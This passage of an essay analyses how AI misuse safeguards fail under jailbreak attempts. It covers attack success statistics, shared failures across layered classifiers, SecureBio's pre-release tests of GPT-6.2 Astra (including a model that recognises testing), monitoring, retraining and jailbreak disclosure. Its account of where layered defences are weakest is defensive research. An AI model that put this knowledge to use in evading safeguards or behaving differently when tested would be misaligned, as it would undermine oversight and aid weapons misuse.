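| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

The easy request is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts, and the medium one within 1,000. The average rises more slowly than either because it includes the hard request. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law only when there are enough very hard requests, distributed in a particular way. This also explained an exception in the 2024 results. Llama 3 8B's safeguards failed faster than the formula predicted because every request could succeed within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

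Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the same idea for forecasting. They make a few attempts at each request, estimate how difficulty varies across the requests, and extend the curve to many more attempts. The version of their forecast that did best in most cases multiplies the share of requests for which all *n* attempts fail by (*n*/*N*)ᵅ to estimate the share for which all *N* would fail. α is small when many requests are very hard. If α is 0.4 and 100 attempts all fail for 40 per cent of requests, the forecast is that 1,000 attempts would all fail for 16 per cent and 10,000 for about 6 per cent.

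With 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that comparing attack methods at one attempt can mislead. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one method began behind another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. The forecast applies only to the kind of requests, attack and grader it was fitted on, and it assumes that attempts on a given request are independent. Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law and reports that, in tests on small open models, the exponent drifts as attempts increase.

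If attempts are independent, the chance of a break can't start rising faster as attempts accumulate. An extra attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed, so each adds a little less than the one before. Doubling the attempts therefore can't more than double the chance of a break, even after averaging over easy and hard requests. If the chance is 2 per cent after ten hours, an attacker who keeps making independent attempts at the same pace has at most a 2.4 per cent chance after twelve. If testers measured 60 per cent at twelve hours, the later attempts must have benefited from the earlier ones or from something the attacker learned elsewhere.

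The smooth curves are good evidence about an attacker who is persistent but doesn't learn, such as a simple program. They can't establish what happens when an attacker learns by studying the safeguard, because the research assumed no such learning.

### Gray Swan's figures for single attempts

Gray Swan's researchers write their own tests, run new models on them and publish the results. They keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. Two of the tests measure the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons breaks a model's safeguards. They cover 54 models and include both single-message attacks and attacks that take several messages.

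In November 2026, Gray Swan reported that the chance of a break for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from the same week, had rates of 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests from public competitions, where participants adapt their methods to the models they are attacking. If Gray Swan replays those attacks unchanged against a newer model, the test is static for that model, and a person who adapted the attacks again might succeed more often.

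With the chemical rate of 1.4 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51,

or about 51 per cent. With the biological rate it is about 77 per cent. Fifty attempts is an afternoon's work for one person, so these figures would be alarming if they were right. However, the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance, whoever makes it, whatever they ask for and whatever they have tried before.

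Differences between attackers and requests lower the true figure. Suppose one in ten combinations of attacker and request succeeds on 14 per cent of attempts and the rest never succeed. The average per attempt is still 1.4 per cent, but the overall chance of a break after 50 attempts is 10 per cent, because nearly all the vulnerable combinations have produced a break and the others have produced none. Any mixture of fixed chances that averages 1.4 per cent gives 51 per cent or less after 50 attempts. Similar attempts also lower the figure, because someone who slightly rewords a failed attack will often fail again for the same reason.

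Account monitoring has the same effect, since a company may close an account long before the fiftieth attempt. Attackers may also switch models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI expects an attacker who is refused by one model to try several others until they give up, attract the attention of security staff or find a model they can break. Switching reduces attempts on the first model, but it may increase the attacker's chance of getting help somewhere.

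The chance of a break is higher when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. The attacker can see from a refusal which part of a request triggered it, and from a partial answer which approach to pursue. The adaptive attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues used this kind of feedback. For such an attacker, the fortieth attempt may be far more likely to work than the first, so the 51 per cent could be much too low.

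51 per cent is probably too high for a casual user who makes 50 similar attempts, and probably too low for a skilled red-teamer with a few days. The per-attempt rate can't show how many attackers there are of each kind.

iAfrica, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, also says that the tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. It gives no figure, and the wording could describe two quite different findings. More attempts produce more breaks even if the safeguard is equally strong each time, as the 51 per cent calculation shows. Alternatively, the chance of a break on each attempt may itself rise as an attacker continues. Gray Swan could separate the two by publishing the success rate within 50 attempts. If more than 51 per cent of attackers broke GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards within 50 attempts, unequal difficulty couldn't explain it, and the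 attempts must have been helping one another.

### The totals from Gray Swan's competition

The people who supply Gray Swan's attacks compete in its Arena, a series of public red-teaming competitions. The newest, Hazard Hunt November '26, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The tracker lists 4,508 red-teamers for it, of whom 1,179 achieved at least one break. Together, the red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8 per cent) were breaks.

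These totals almost certainly cover only that competition, not the whole Arena. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, and it reports 8.5 million conversations across all 19 competitions since September 2024. Every conversation contains at least one message, so 5.7 million messages can't cover them all. The model counts don't match, though, since Gray Swan gives 24 for the competition and 26 beside the totals. A 2025 competition on AI agents, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, has separate totals of 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks (Gray Swan, 2025).

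The November figures show that a pooled success rate reveals little about individual attackers. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages. If every message had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of working, a participant who sent that many would be practically certain to succeed, and one who sent only 11 would have a 26 per cent chance. Yet only 26 per cent of participants succeeded. Either most of them stopped after a handful of messages or the chance of success differed greatly from person to person, and both are probably true.

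Successful participants averaged 133 breaks each. People who found a working method could have reused it many times, as one would expect with universal jailbreaks, but a few very active competitors could also have raised the average by trying many separate attacks. The share of attempts that succeeded also varied by model, from 0.3 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A participant who concentrated on the easiest model could therefore collect breaks much faster than one who kept trying the hardest.

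### How sudden failures average into a smooth curve

An attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer to their next request jumps from near zero to near certainty when they find a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* describes such a jailbreak as "a reusable key".

Attackers find their methods at different times, so averaging their results hides the sudden jump in each attacker's success. The illustrative table below shows the share of harmful requests that each of five attackers can get answered as each finds a universal jailbreak. For simplicity, each jailbreak here works on every harmful request.

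| Attacker | Finds a jailbreak at | After 10 hours | After 20 hours | After 30 hours | After 40 hours | After 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hour 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | Hour 15 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | Hour 25 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D | Hour 35 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| E | Hour 45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

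The average rises by the same amount every ten hours, although no attacker made gradual progress. Suppose that on a second service each attacker finds one narrow jailbreak after another, so that all five can get 20 per cent of requests answered after ten hours, 40 per cent after 20, and so on. The two services have identical averages.

Although both services average 40 per cent, they aren't equally dangerous. If building a weapon takes nearly all the answers, after 20 hours the first service has already given two people what they need, while the second has given nobody enough. A company that saw only the average couldn't tell which situation it was in. It would also misjudge the repair, because the first service has one or two methods to block and the second has dozens of small ones.

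The average for the whole service can also rise abruptly if attackers find their jailbreaks at about the same time. If the five discoveries in the table had all come between hours 21 and 25, the average would be zero after 20 hours and 100 per cent after 30. This could happen if breaking the safeguards takes most people a similar amount of work. The results of Anthropic's 2025 public challenge looked somewhat like this, with all four successes in the last two days, but four people are too few to be sure.

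Safeguards could also fail suddenly because someone publishes a method and everybody else gets it at once. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) simulated this for a hypothetical AI assistant and attackers with little relevant experience. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak becomes available at a chosen moment and the safeguards fail completely. The attackers still need time to use the answers, so the risk of serious harm rises quickly but doesn't jump. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit. Those settings are invented, and the authors accept that some kinds of harm could happen much faster.

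Real steps are often lower than the ones in the table. For example, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search completed only a tenth of the CyberGym tasks with the safeguards running. An attacker who found it would gain something immediately but still have most of the work to do. Partial steps of different heights average into an even smoother curve, which makes the pooled figures harder to interpret.

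### Recording each attacker separately

Testers can tell these patterns apart if they keep a separate record for each attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose drawing one curve per red-teamer, plotting the number of harmful requests that person has got answered against the hours they have spent evading the safeguards. They would grade each answer from 0 for useless to 1 for as helpful as the same model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak would appear as a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, and a series of narrow jailbreaks as a slope or a staircase of small steps.

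Closing red-teamers' accounts during such a test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Clymer and colleagues would instead tell a red-teamer when the company would have closed the account, and add a time penalty to the red-teamer's record. A separate team would set the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. This makes the results easier to compare, though it assumes that a banned attacker starts again.

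They then combine the individual curves into a single function that gives the probability of each number of answered requests after any amount of time. For the first service in the illustration, it would show a 40 per cent chance that all requests are answered after 20 hours and a 60 per cent chance that none are. A trend line through the average would lose this important information.

The record also has to include people who never succeed, because leaving them out would make jailbreaks look quicker to find than they are. In Gray Swan's competition, 3,329 of the 4,508 participants never succeeded. Testers also need to know how many messages each person sent, since a failure after 2,000 messages is much stronger evidence that a safeguard holds than a failure after five.

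For a competition like the one in November, the most useful comparison would be the share of each successful participant's messages that broke a particular model before and after their first break on it. If that share typically rose from almost nothing to more than half, most breaks were coming from reusable methods, but if it barely changed, people were finding each break separately. The comparison has to be model by model because a participant who developed a method on an easier model may break the next one with their first message, and the second model's record would not include the hours spent developing the method.

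## What still protects after one safeguard is broken

A jailbreak that gets past one safeguard does little harm if another safeguard stops the answer, or if the company notices and closes the gap before the attacker makes much use of it. People who expect collapse think that safeguards share weaknesses, so one method tends to defeat several, and that repairs come too late to matter. Developers are more hopeful because they expect an attacker who gets past one safeguard to face another. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the remaining safeguards can also limit the harm or alert staff who can step in.

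### What three layers are worth

Suppose a service has refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier, and each misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. If the three fail independently, the share of harmful requests that gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption here. It means that a request which fooled the input classifier is no more likely than any other to fool the model or the output classifier. In practice a request that fools one safeguard is probably unusual in some way, and the same oddity may fool the others.

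Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for this, called the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. It splits each layer's failures into two parts. A fraction β strikes all the layers at once for a shared reason, and the remainder occurs independently. If each of three layers misses a share *q* of requests, the share that gets past all three is about

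β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)³.

If a tenth of each layer's misses are shared, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and the second is 0.09³, or about 0.07 per cent. The total is about 1.1 per cent, nearly 11 times the figure for independent layers, and almost all of it comes from shared failures. The table gives the total for other values of β, with three and four equally good layers.

| Share of misses common to all layers (β) | Gets past three layers | Gets past four layers |
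|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

A fourth layer cuts failures to a tenth if the layers are independent, but hardly changes them if the layers share a tenth of their misses. A company would then gain much more by making its three existing layers less alike. Halving the shared fraction, β, to 5 per cent would reduce the total failure rate to about 0.6 per cent.

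The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer. A real one might defeat two of the three, and engineers have more elaborate models for such cases. The model also doesn't account for attackers who choose requests to exploit the layers' weaknesses. Someone who sent different harmful requests at random would need about 1,000 tries, on average, to get one past three independent layers, and about 93 if β were 10 per cent. An adaptive attacker looks for requests that every layer misses. In 2025 FAR.AI reported that a staged attack got harmful answers to 71 per cent of requests from a set of layered safeguards that had stopped all the more conventional attacks the researchers tried on the same requests.

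### Why AI safeguards may fail together

AI safeguards built from the same model can share weaknesses, just as Fukushima's backup generators did because they shared a location. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a classifier may be a copy of the model it protects, instructed to judge instead of answer. It then has the same knowledge gaps, so an obscure term or a rare language that confuses the model is likely to confuse the classifier too. A smaller model from the same family probably has many of the same gaps.

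The layers may also share training data. A company that collects jailbreaks from its red-teamers will naturally use them to train both the model's refusals and its classifiers. Both layers then become good at recognising the same attacks, and neither has been trained on an attack that no red-teamer thought of. If the company writes one policy and trains every layer to enforce it, a harmful task missing from the policy gets past all of them.

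Some layers depend on others by design. If human reviewers see only the conversations that classifiers flag, they can correct false alarms and decide what to do about real attacks, but they can't catch the attacks the classifiers miss, even those a person would easily recognise. A company could cheaply reduce this dependence by also sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged conversations, or a sample chosen by a system built in a different way.

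There is also evidence that one AI layer can catch attacks that another misses. Anthropic's probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes, and in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests a text classifier stopped most of the prompts that had completely evaded a probe. So β is probably well below 100 per cent for some pairs of safeguards. No developer appears to have published β for a commercial service.

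Measuring the overlap between layers would not be hard. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test controls one at a time, which makes each component's weaknesses easier to find, and in combination, which shows how the whole system behaves. They could calculate the overlap by running the same attacks both ways. Suppose, in an invented test of 1,000 attacks, each of three layers alone misses 100, and 12 attacks get past all three. Independent layers would have let through about one. The formula gives a β of about 11 per cent. The test would have to include some attacks adapted to the service being tested, because layers that fail on different old jailbreaks may still share a weakness to new ones.

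### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

In autumn 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had a rare chance to examine the safeguard layers of a leading model separately. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, before the public release on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) presents the results.

OpenAI supplied several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One, which SecureBio calls "railfree" and OpenAI never released, had neither the model's own safeguards nor the biological classifiers around it. Another kept the model's own safeguards but had the classifiers switched off. Three more had the full safeguards that OpenAI planned for its customers.

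Tests of the variants without classifiers show the abilities that the safeguards have to contain. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. The score, which excludes questions the model refused, was roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. The new model did worse than its predecessor on some other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability.

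Companies that make DNA to order check each order to stop people from buying the genetic material of dangerous pathogens. SecureBio also ran a test, called Advanced Screening Evasion, of whether an AI agent can help someone get past those checks. The railfree variant scored 69.8 per cent, slightly below the 72.8 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant. A safe model should refuse the task, and the table shows how often each variant did.

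| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model's own safeguards | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |
| Early variant | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant | On | Off | 100% |
| Three production variants | On | On | 100% |

The 2.1 per cent was a surprise because the earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio tested before release with their classifiers off, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this test. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this reduces the direct risk, but warns that the same help could work for a harmful sequence.

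SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the updated variant refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

Classifiers blocked every request to the production variants throughout the assessment. A tester with access only to the finished service would have recorded a 100 per cent refusal rate both in October, when the model itself refused almost nothing, and after OpenAI had corrected it, and so would have missed the model's failure.

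Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifiers miss 5 per cent of cleverly disguised requests and the model independently fails to refuse 5 per cent of them. One disguised request in 400 gets through. If the model's refusal rate then falls from 95 per cent to 2.1 per cent, almost one in 20 gets through, about 20 times as many. Testers who tried 20 disguised requests on the weakened service would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure, so they could easily miss the loss. But an attacker who beat the classifiers would find that the model refused almost nothing. Hidden losses of this kind can turn a gradual failure into a sudden one.

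SecureBio similarly argues that a model's own refusals may be the only automatic safeguard left if attackers bypass the classifiers or a company turns them off for customers it trusts, such as a vaccine laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies should require good security from these customers, since a criminal could otherwise get the same access by breaking into their systems.

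The rise in refusals from 2.1 to 100 per cent within about a week could mean that OpenAI restored the model's general caution about biology, or that it mainly repaired the model's behaviour on the kind of task SecureBio had reported. The same benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, and because it is fixed, it doesn't show how the model responds to attackers who adapt. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand, which is a useful check, but SecureBio's headline refusal figures come from the benchmark.

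OpenAI may have found a wider problem. In a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that it changed how readily both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Thezvi considers the problem only partly solved. The passage doesn't mention SecureBio's finding, so the two may have separate causes. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often than it does in ordinary use, which would inflate measured refusal rates.

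An earlier assessment suggests that combining layers helps with ordinary harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results on BioTIER, a collection of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 per cent of the safe ones. The best models refused more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts by combining the model's own refusals with safeguards around it.

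### Noticing an attack that has worked

Account monitoring can still help after every real-time safeguard has failed, because an attacker usually needs more than one answer. Monitoring therefore has many chances to detect the attack, while a classifier that reads a single exchange has one. Suppose an attacker spreads 40 steps of a project over eight accounts, with five requests in each, and every request may look innocent by itself. A system that compares accounts could detect that all eight opened in the same week, use the same payment card or work on different pieces of the same unusual problem.

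A company can search only the conversations it has kept. If it keeps them for 30 days, an attacker who spreads a project evenly over three months never has more than about a third of it on file. Longer retention makes such projects easier to detect but reduces the privacy of other users.

Stored conversations also help repair a safeguard. When somebody reports a new jailbreak, the company can train a detector for it and run the detector over old conversations to find out who used the method before the report and what they obtained. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such searches to find classifiers' blind spots. These searches also reduce the common-cause problem, because the new detector is based on information that the original safeguards lacked.

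Monitoring may catch a user only after the model has given a harmful answer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes hundreds of users who asked OpenAI's chatbot how to make poisons or biological weapons over roughly a year. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but those users already had the guides. It reported none of the cases to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. The article doesn't give a detection time or establish whether the guides contained anything unavailable in a library.

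Companies also learn of jailbreaks through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks of one model, GPT-5.5, into a continuing private programme for its leading models (OpenAI, 2026). It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and may pay smaller amounts for partial successes. A continuing programme helps because a new model can reopen gaps that its developer had closed in the last one.

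A bounty uncovers a weakness only if the person who finds it chooses to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious finder may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on a black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

### Retraining on a few examples

Once a company has seen a new jailbreak, it needs to block the jailbreak's many variations as well as the exact prompt. In 2024 Alwin Peng and colleagues tested a method they called rapid response, in which a language model takes one or a few examples of an attack and writes many more in the same style. The company then uses these to update its safeguards quickly. The researchers expected some attacks to get past any defence, and wanted to know how much protection a company could recover after the first one.

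The researchers compared five ways to use the extra examples. Retraining an input classifier on them worked best. Starting from a single example of each attack strategy, this method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on attacks unlike those in the training set. A hypothetical strategy that had worked on 48 per cent of requests would then work on less than 0.2 per cent in the first case and no more than about 3 per cent in the second. The method worked better when a more capable model wrote the examples and when there were more of them.

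These results support the idea that safeguards can recover quickly, and Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 was similarly effective against the reported technique. But the difference between 240 and 15 matters because it reflects much weaker protection against attacks that differed somewhat from the original. An attacker who has just lost a method will try to change it as much as necessary.

Peng and colleagues did not test that attacker. They tested the repaired safeguards against a prepared set of attacks, which makes it a static test, though a harder one than most. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, the next step would be to let people study and attack the retrained classifier, retrain it again, and repeat, measuring how long each new attack takes. The safeguard is getting stronger if that time grows, but not if it stays the same.

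The experiment also began with the example already identified. In a real service, somebody has to notice the attack first, and that may take much longer than the retraining. An attacker who needs only one complete answer may get it before the retraining is done. Rapid response therefore works better against harms that need many requests, such as a long hacking campaign, than against a single set of dangerous instructions.

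Each retraining may also make the classifier wrongly flag more requests from ordinary users, as Anthropic's repair did for programmers. A company that repairs its classifier twenty times a year has to check the total increase in false alarms, not just the increase from each repair.

A repair also has to hold in the next model. The Frontier Model Forum describes training on newly found jailbreaks as a baseline defence that can become a game of cat and mouse and may fail against novel attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked, then ran new automated attacks. Retesting old jailbreaks is the right way to catch a repair that has stopped working. A new version can still lose protection. OpenAI later saw jailbreak resistance fall in GPT-6.2, and SecureBio found refusals missing.

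### Where to report a jailbreak

Fast retraining is of little use if the person who finds a jailbreak has nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that this was usually the case. Among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Where Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta had programmes for reporting security flaws, these excluded jailbreaks and covered only conventional problems such as access to other users' accounts.

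They tried the alternatives built into Google's products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has no place to describe the method. A separate form for legal complaints comes with a notice that sending it does not guarantee action. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

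Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that repairing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both are partly right, because a classifier can quickly learn to recognise a new family of attacks, but the weakness in the model that made the attacks possible may remain for years. It makes sense to do the quick repair while the slow one continues, so the need for long-term work is hardly a reason to turn reports away.

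They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages replies. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that somebody could later use to show it knew of the danger. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason, and a busy or disorganised safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, so one method can break safeguards across the industry. A researcher who reports such a method to one company's reward programme under a confidentiality agreement may not be free to warn the other companies or a government.

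Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change this in two stages. Companies could start immediately on their own by limiting confidentiality to the harmful outputs and full prompts, and by letting researchers warn governments and other affected developers and describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. Reporting would stay open all year and cover every severe kind of harm, and companies would regularly exchange data on jailbreaks and the repairs that worked.

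Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports from anyone whose identity it had checked. It would grade them, alert all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep the details secret for a limited time while the developers fixed the problem. The finder would then receive credit and a reward funded jointly by the developers. The clearinghouse would be modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws in much the same way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process.

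The proposed clearinghouse would remove most of the delay between the discovery of a jailbreak and all the affected companies hearing about it. But it would hold working methods for getting help with weapons from several companies' models, which a thief could use at once, and the comparison with software makes this risk easy to underrate. It would need very good security and would depend on developers who can't be forced to take part. It would also have to keep old jailbreaks for retesting, because a jailbreak can return with the next model, while a software flaw tends to stay fixed after a patch.

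Some of what they ask for has begun to appear. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 takes reports from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and lets researchers tell other affected companies. It pays nothing and covers only one domain. Anthropic's programme for biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks remained closed, which leads Barton-Cooper and Gleave to think the company opened the cybersecurity one because of pressure from the suspension. OpenAI's biological programme now runs all year but is still private. The Frontier Model Forum's November framework gives companies a common way to grade cybersecurity jailbreaks, but it doesn't create a place to report them.

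Companies can already share information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Publications* list includes an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a paper on incident reporting and response from May 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use the agreement, which would show whether members tell one another about the jailbreaks they learn of.

### How long a gap stays open

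The length of time between the discovery of a jailbreak and its repair has a large effect on how much protection a service gives. Suppose that somebody finds a new universal jailbreak every 30 days on average, at random moments, and that each one works for an average of *T* days before the company closes it. The share of the time during which at least one is working is

1 − e^(−*T*/30).

| Average time a jailbreak works | Share of the time with at least one working |
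|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% |
| 7 days | 21% |
| 14 days | 37% |
| 30 days | 63% |

The same safeguards, broken at the same rate, leave the service open 3 per cent of the time if repairs take a day and 63 per cent if they take a month. Repair time is counted from when an attacker first has the method, so a company that repairs every reported jailbreak within a day gains little if reports arrive three weeks late.

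Published repair times would do much to settle whether detection and repair make up for broken safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time to repair for each model. Without waiting for the clearinghouse, companies could record when each serious jailbreak first appeared in their logs, when they learned of it, when the repair went live and when someone outside the company confirmed that it worked. They could publish averages over several months without revealing the methods to attackers.

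The figures would have to include jailbreaks that are not yet fixed, because leaving them out would make repairs look faster than they are. The longest delays matter more than the average, since one universal jailbreak that works for six months can do more harm than 20 that each work for a day. Companies would also need to record old jailbreaks that start working again on a new model.

So far there are only scattered public examples of how long companies take to respond to safeguard failures. According to SecureBio's dates, OpenAI supplied updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra seven days after it received the preliminary findings, but the defect was in an unreleased model, the tester was cooperative, and a launch date was approaching. Anthropic took about two weeks with Fable 5, while the model was switched off and the company was in a dispute with the government. Neither case shows how long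 a company needs when attackers are already using a jailbreak that nobody has reported to it.

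## Testing beyond the assumed attacker to measure the margin

The margin is how far an attacker would have to exceed a company's assumptions to find the next jailbreak. A company can repair jailbreaks quickly without knowing its margin, and people disagree about whether anyone can measure it. Nasr and colleagues think testers can only try to break a defence and report that they failed, which leaves little to quantify. Companies publish testing hours and reward sizes as though these measured strength. Nuclear regulators faced a similar question after Fukushima and asked operators to work out where each plant would fail, in addition to showing that it met its design requirements.

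### The European stress tests of 2011

In March 2011 EU leaders called for a safety review of all the Union's nuclear plants, which had more than 140 reactors. ENSREG, the group of national nuclear regulators that designed the review with the European Commission, describes these "stress tests" as targeted reassessments of the plants' safety margins. Operators relied on calculation, inspection and engineering judgment because they couldn't flood a working reactor as a test. The procedure is easiest to follow in *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), which FANC, Belgium's nuclear regulator, wrote for the country's plants.

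An operator starts with the design basis. For flooding, it states the water level the engineers designed the plant for, how they chose that level and whether their reasoning still holds. It also checks whether the plant matched its design on 30 June 2011 and reports any known deviations.

The operator then works out which buildings and equipment would flood first if the water rose past that level, and how high it could go before the fuel suffered severe damage. It also identifies each cliff edge, such as the height at which water comes over a dike and starts to flood the site.

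The operator then assumes that the plant loses its protections one at a time, "irrespective of the probability of this loss". The plant first loses the electricity grid for several days, then its ordinary backup generators as well, and then any backup of a different kind. At each stage the operator states how long the plant could last before severe fuel damage became unavoidable. It does the same for the loss of the river or sea water that cools the plant, then of any alternative source, and then of power and cooling together. It has to assume that no heavy equipment reaches the site for 72 hours and no light equipment for 24. If one event could plausibly disable every reactor on the site, the operator has to treat them all as damaged at once.

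Finally, the operator looks for measures that would move each cliff edge further away. In an invented example, a plant that has lost all its generators can run essential equipment on batteries for eight hours, and fuel damage becomes unavoidable three hours after the batteries run out. A second set of batteries would delay that point from hour 11 to hour 19, which is still before a portable generator arrives at hour 24. A generator stored on high ground at the site would delay it by days, leaving enough time for the portable one to arrive.

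Operators had to report by the end of October 2011 and national regulators by the end of December. Teams of about seven reviewers then checked each national report, and no reviewer could review their own country's report. Regulators were to publish the reports unless this would harm security or another legally protected interest.

Critics found gaps in the European nuclear stress tests. Greens/EFA (2011), the Green group in the European Parliament, published a study objecting that the specifications had no criteria for deciding whether a plant was robust, ignored ageing, and relied heavily on the operators' own safety documents, many of them out of date. Greenpeace (2012) added that the tests left out design faults. National regulators chose their own methods of investigation, according to EU Monitor, and the European Commission acknowledged that participation was voluntary and that it could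 not guarantee the safety of any plant. The European specification also left out terrorist attacks, which the Belgian one covered (World Nuclear News, *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'*). Anyone who adapts the procedure for AI would have to fill these gaps, since every attack on a safeguard is deliberate and the company under test supplies most of the evidence.

### A margin that allows for doubt

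The stress tests mainly produced lists of weak points and of times until failure. For earthquakes, engineers also have a single number, which comes from a method called seismic margin assessment. Its name is "high confidence of low probability of failure". It means the strength of shaking at which engineers are 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5 per cent. The usual formula is

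capacity = *A* × e^(−1.645 × (*R* + *U*)).

Here *A* is the median capacity, the level of shaking at which a component is as likely to fail as to survive. *R* measures how much the outcome varies between earthquakes of the same strength, and *U* measures the engineers' uncertainty about *A*. Both are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, and 5 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

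Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers designed a plant for shaking of 0.2 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A pump in the plant has a median capacity of 0.9 g, *R* is 0.25 and *U* is 0.35. The formula gives a high-confidence capacity of about 0.34 g. The median is 4.5 times the design level, but the high-confidence capacity is only 1.7 times that level, so an operator who quoted the median would claim far more margin than it could justify.

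To extend this from components to the whole plant, engineers commonly use the lowest capacity among components that must all work, and the highest among backups when any one of them is enough. Having more backups doesn't by itself raise the rating, because an earthquake shakes them all at once. Applied to AI safeguards that an attacker can try to beat with a single trick, this rule would rate a service only as strong as its best layer.

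### Carrying the procedure over to safeguards

No one appears to have published a version of the nuclear stress test for AI misuse safeguards. The version below adapts nuclear practice and uses parts of existing work on testing safeguards.

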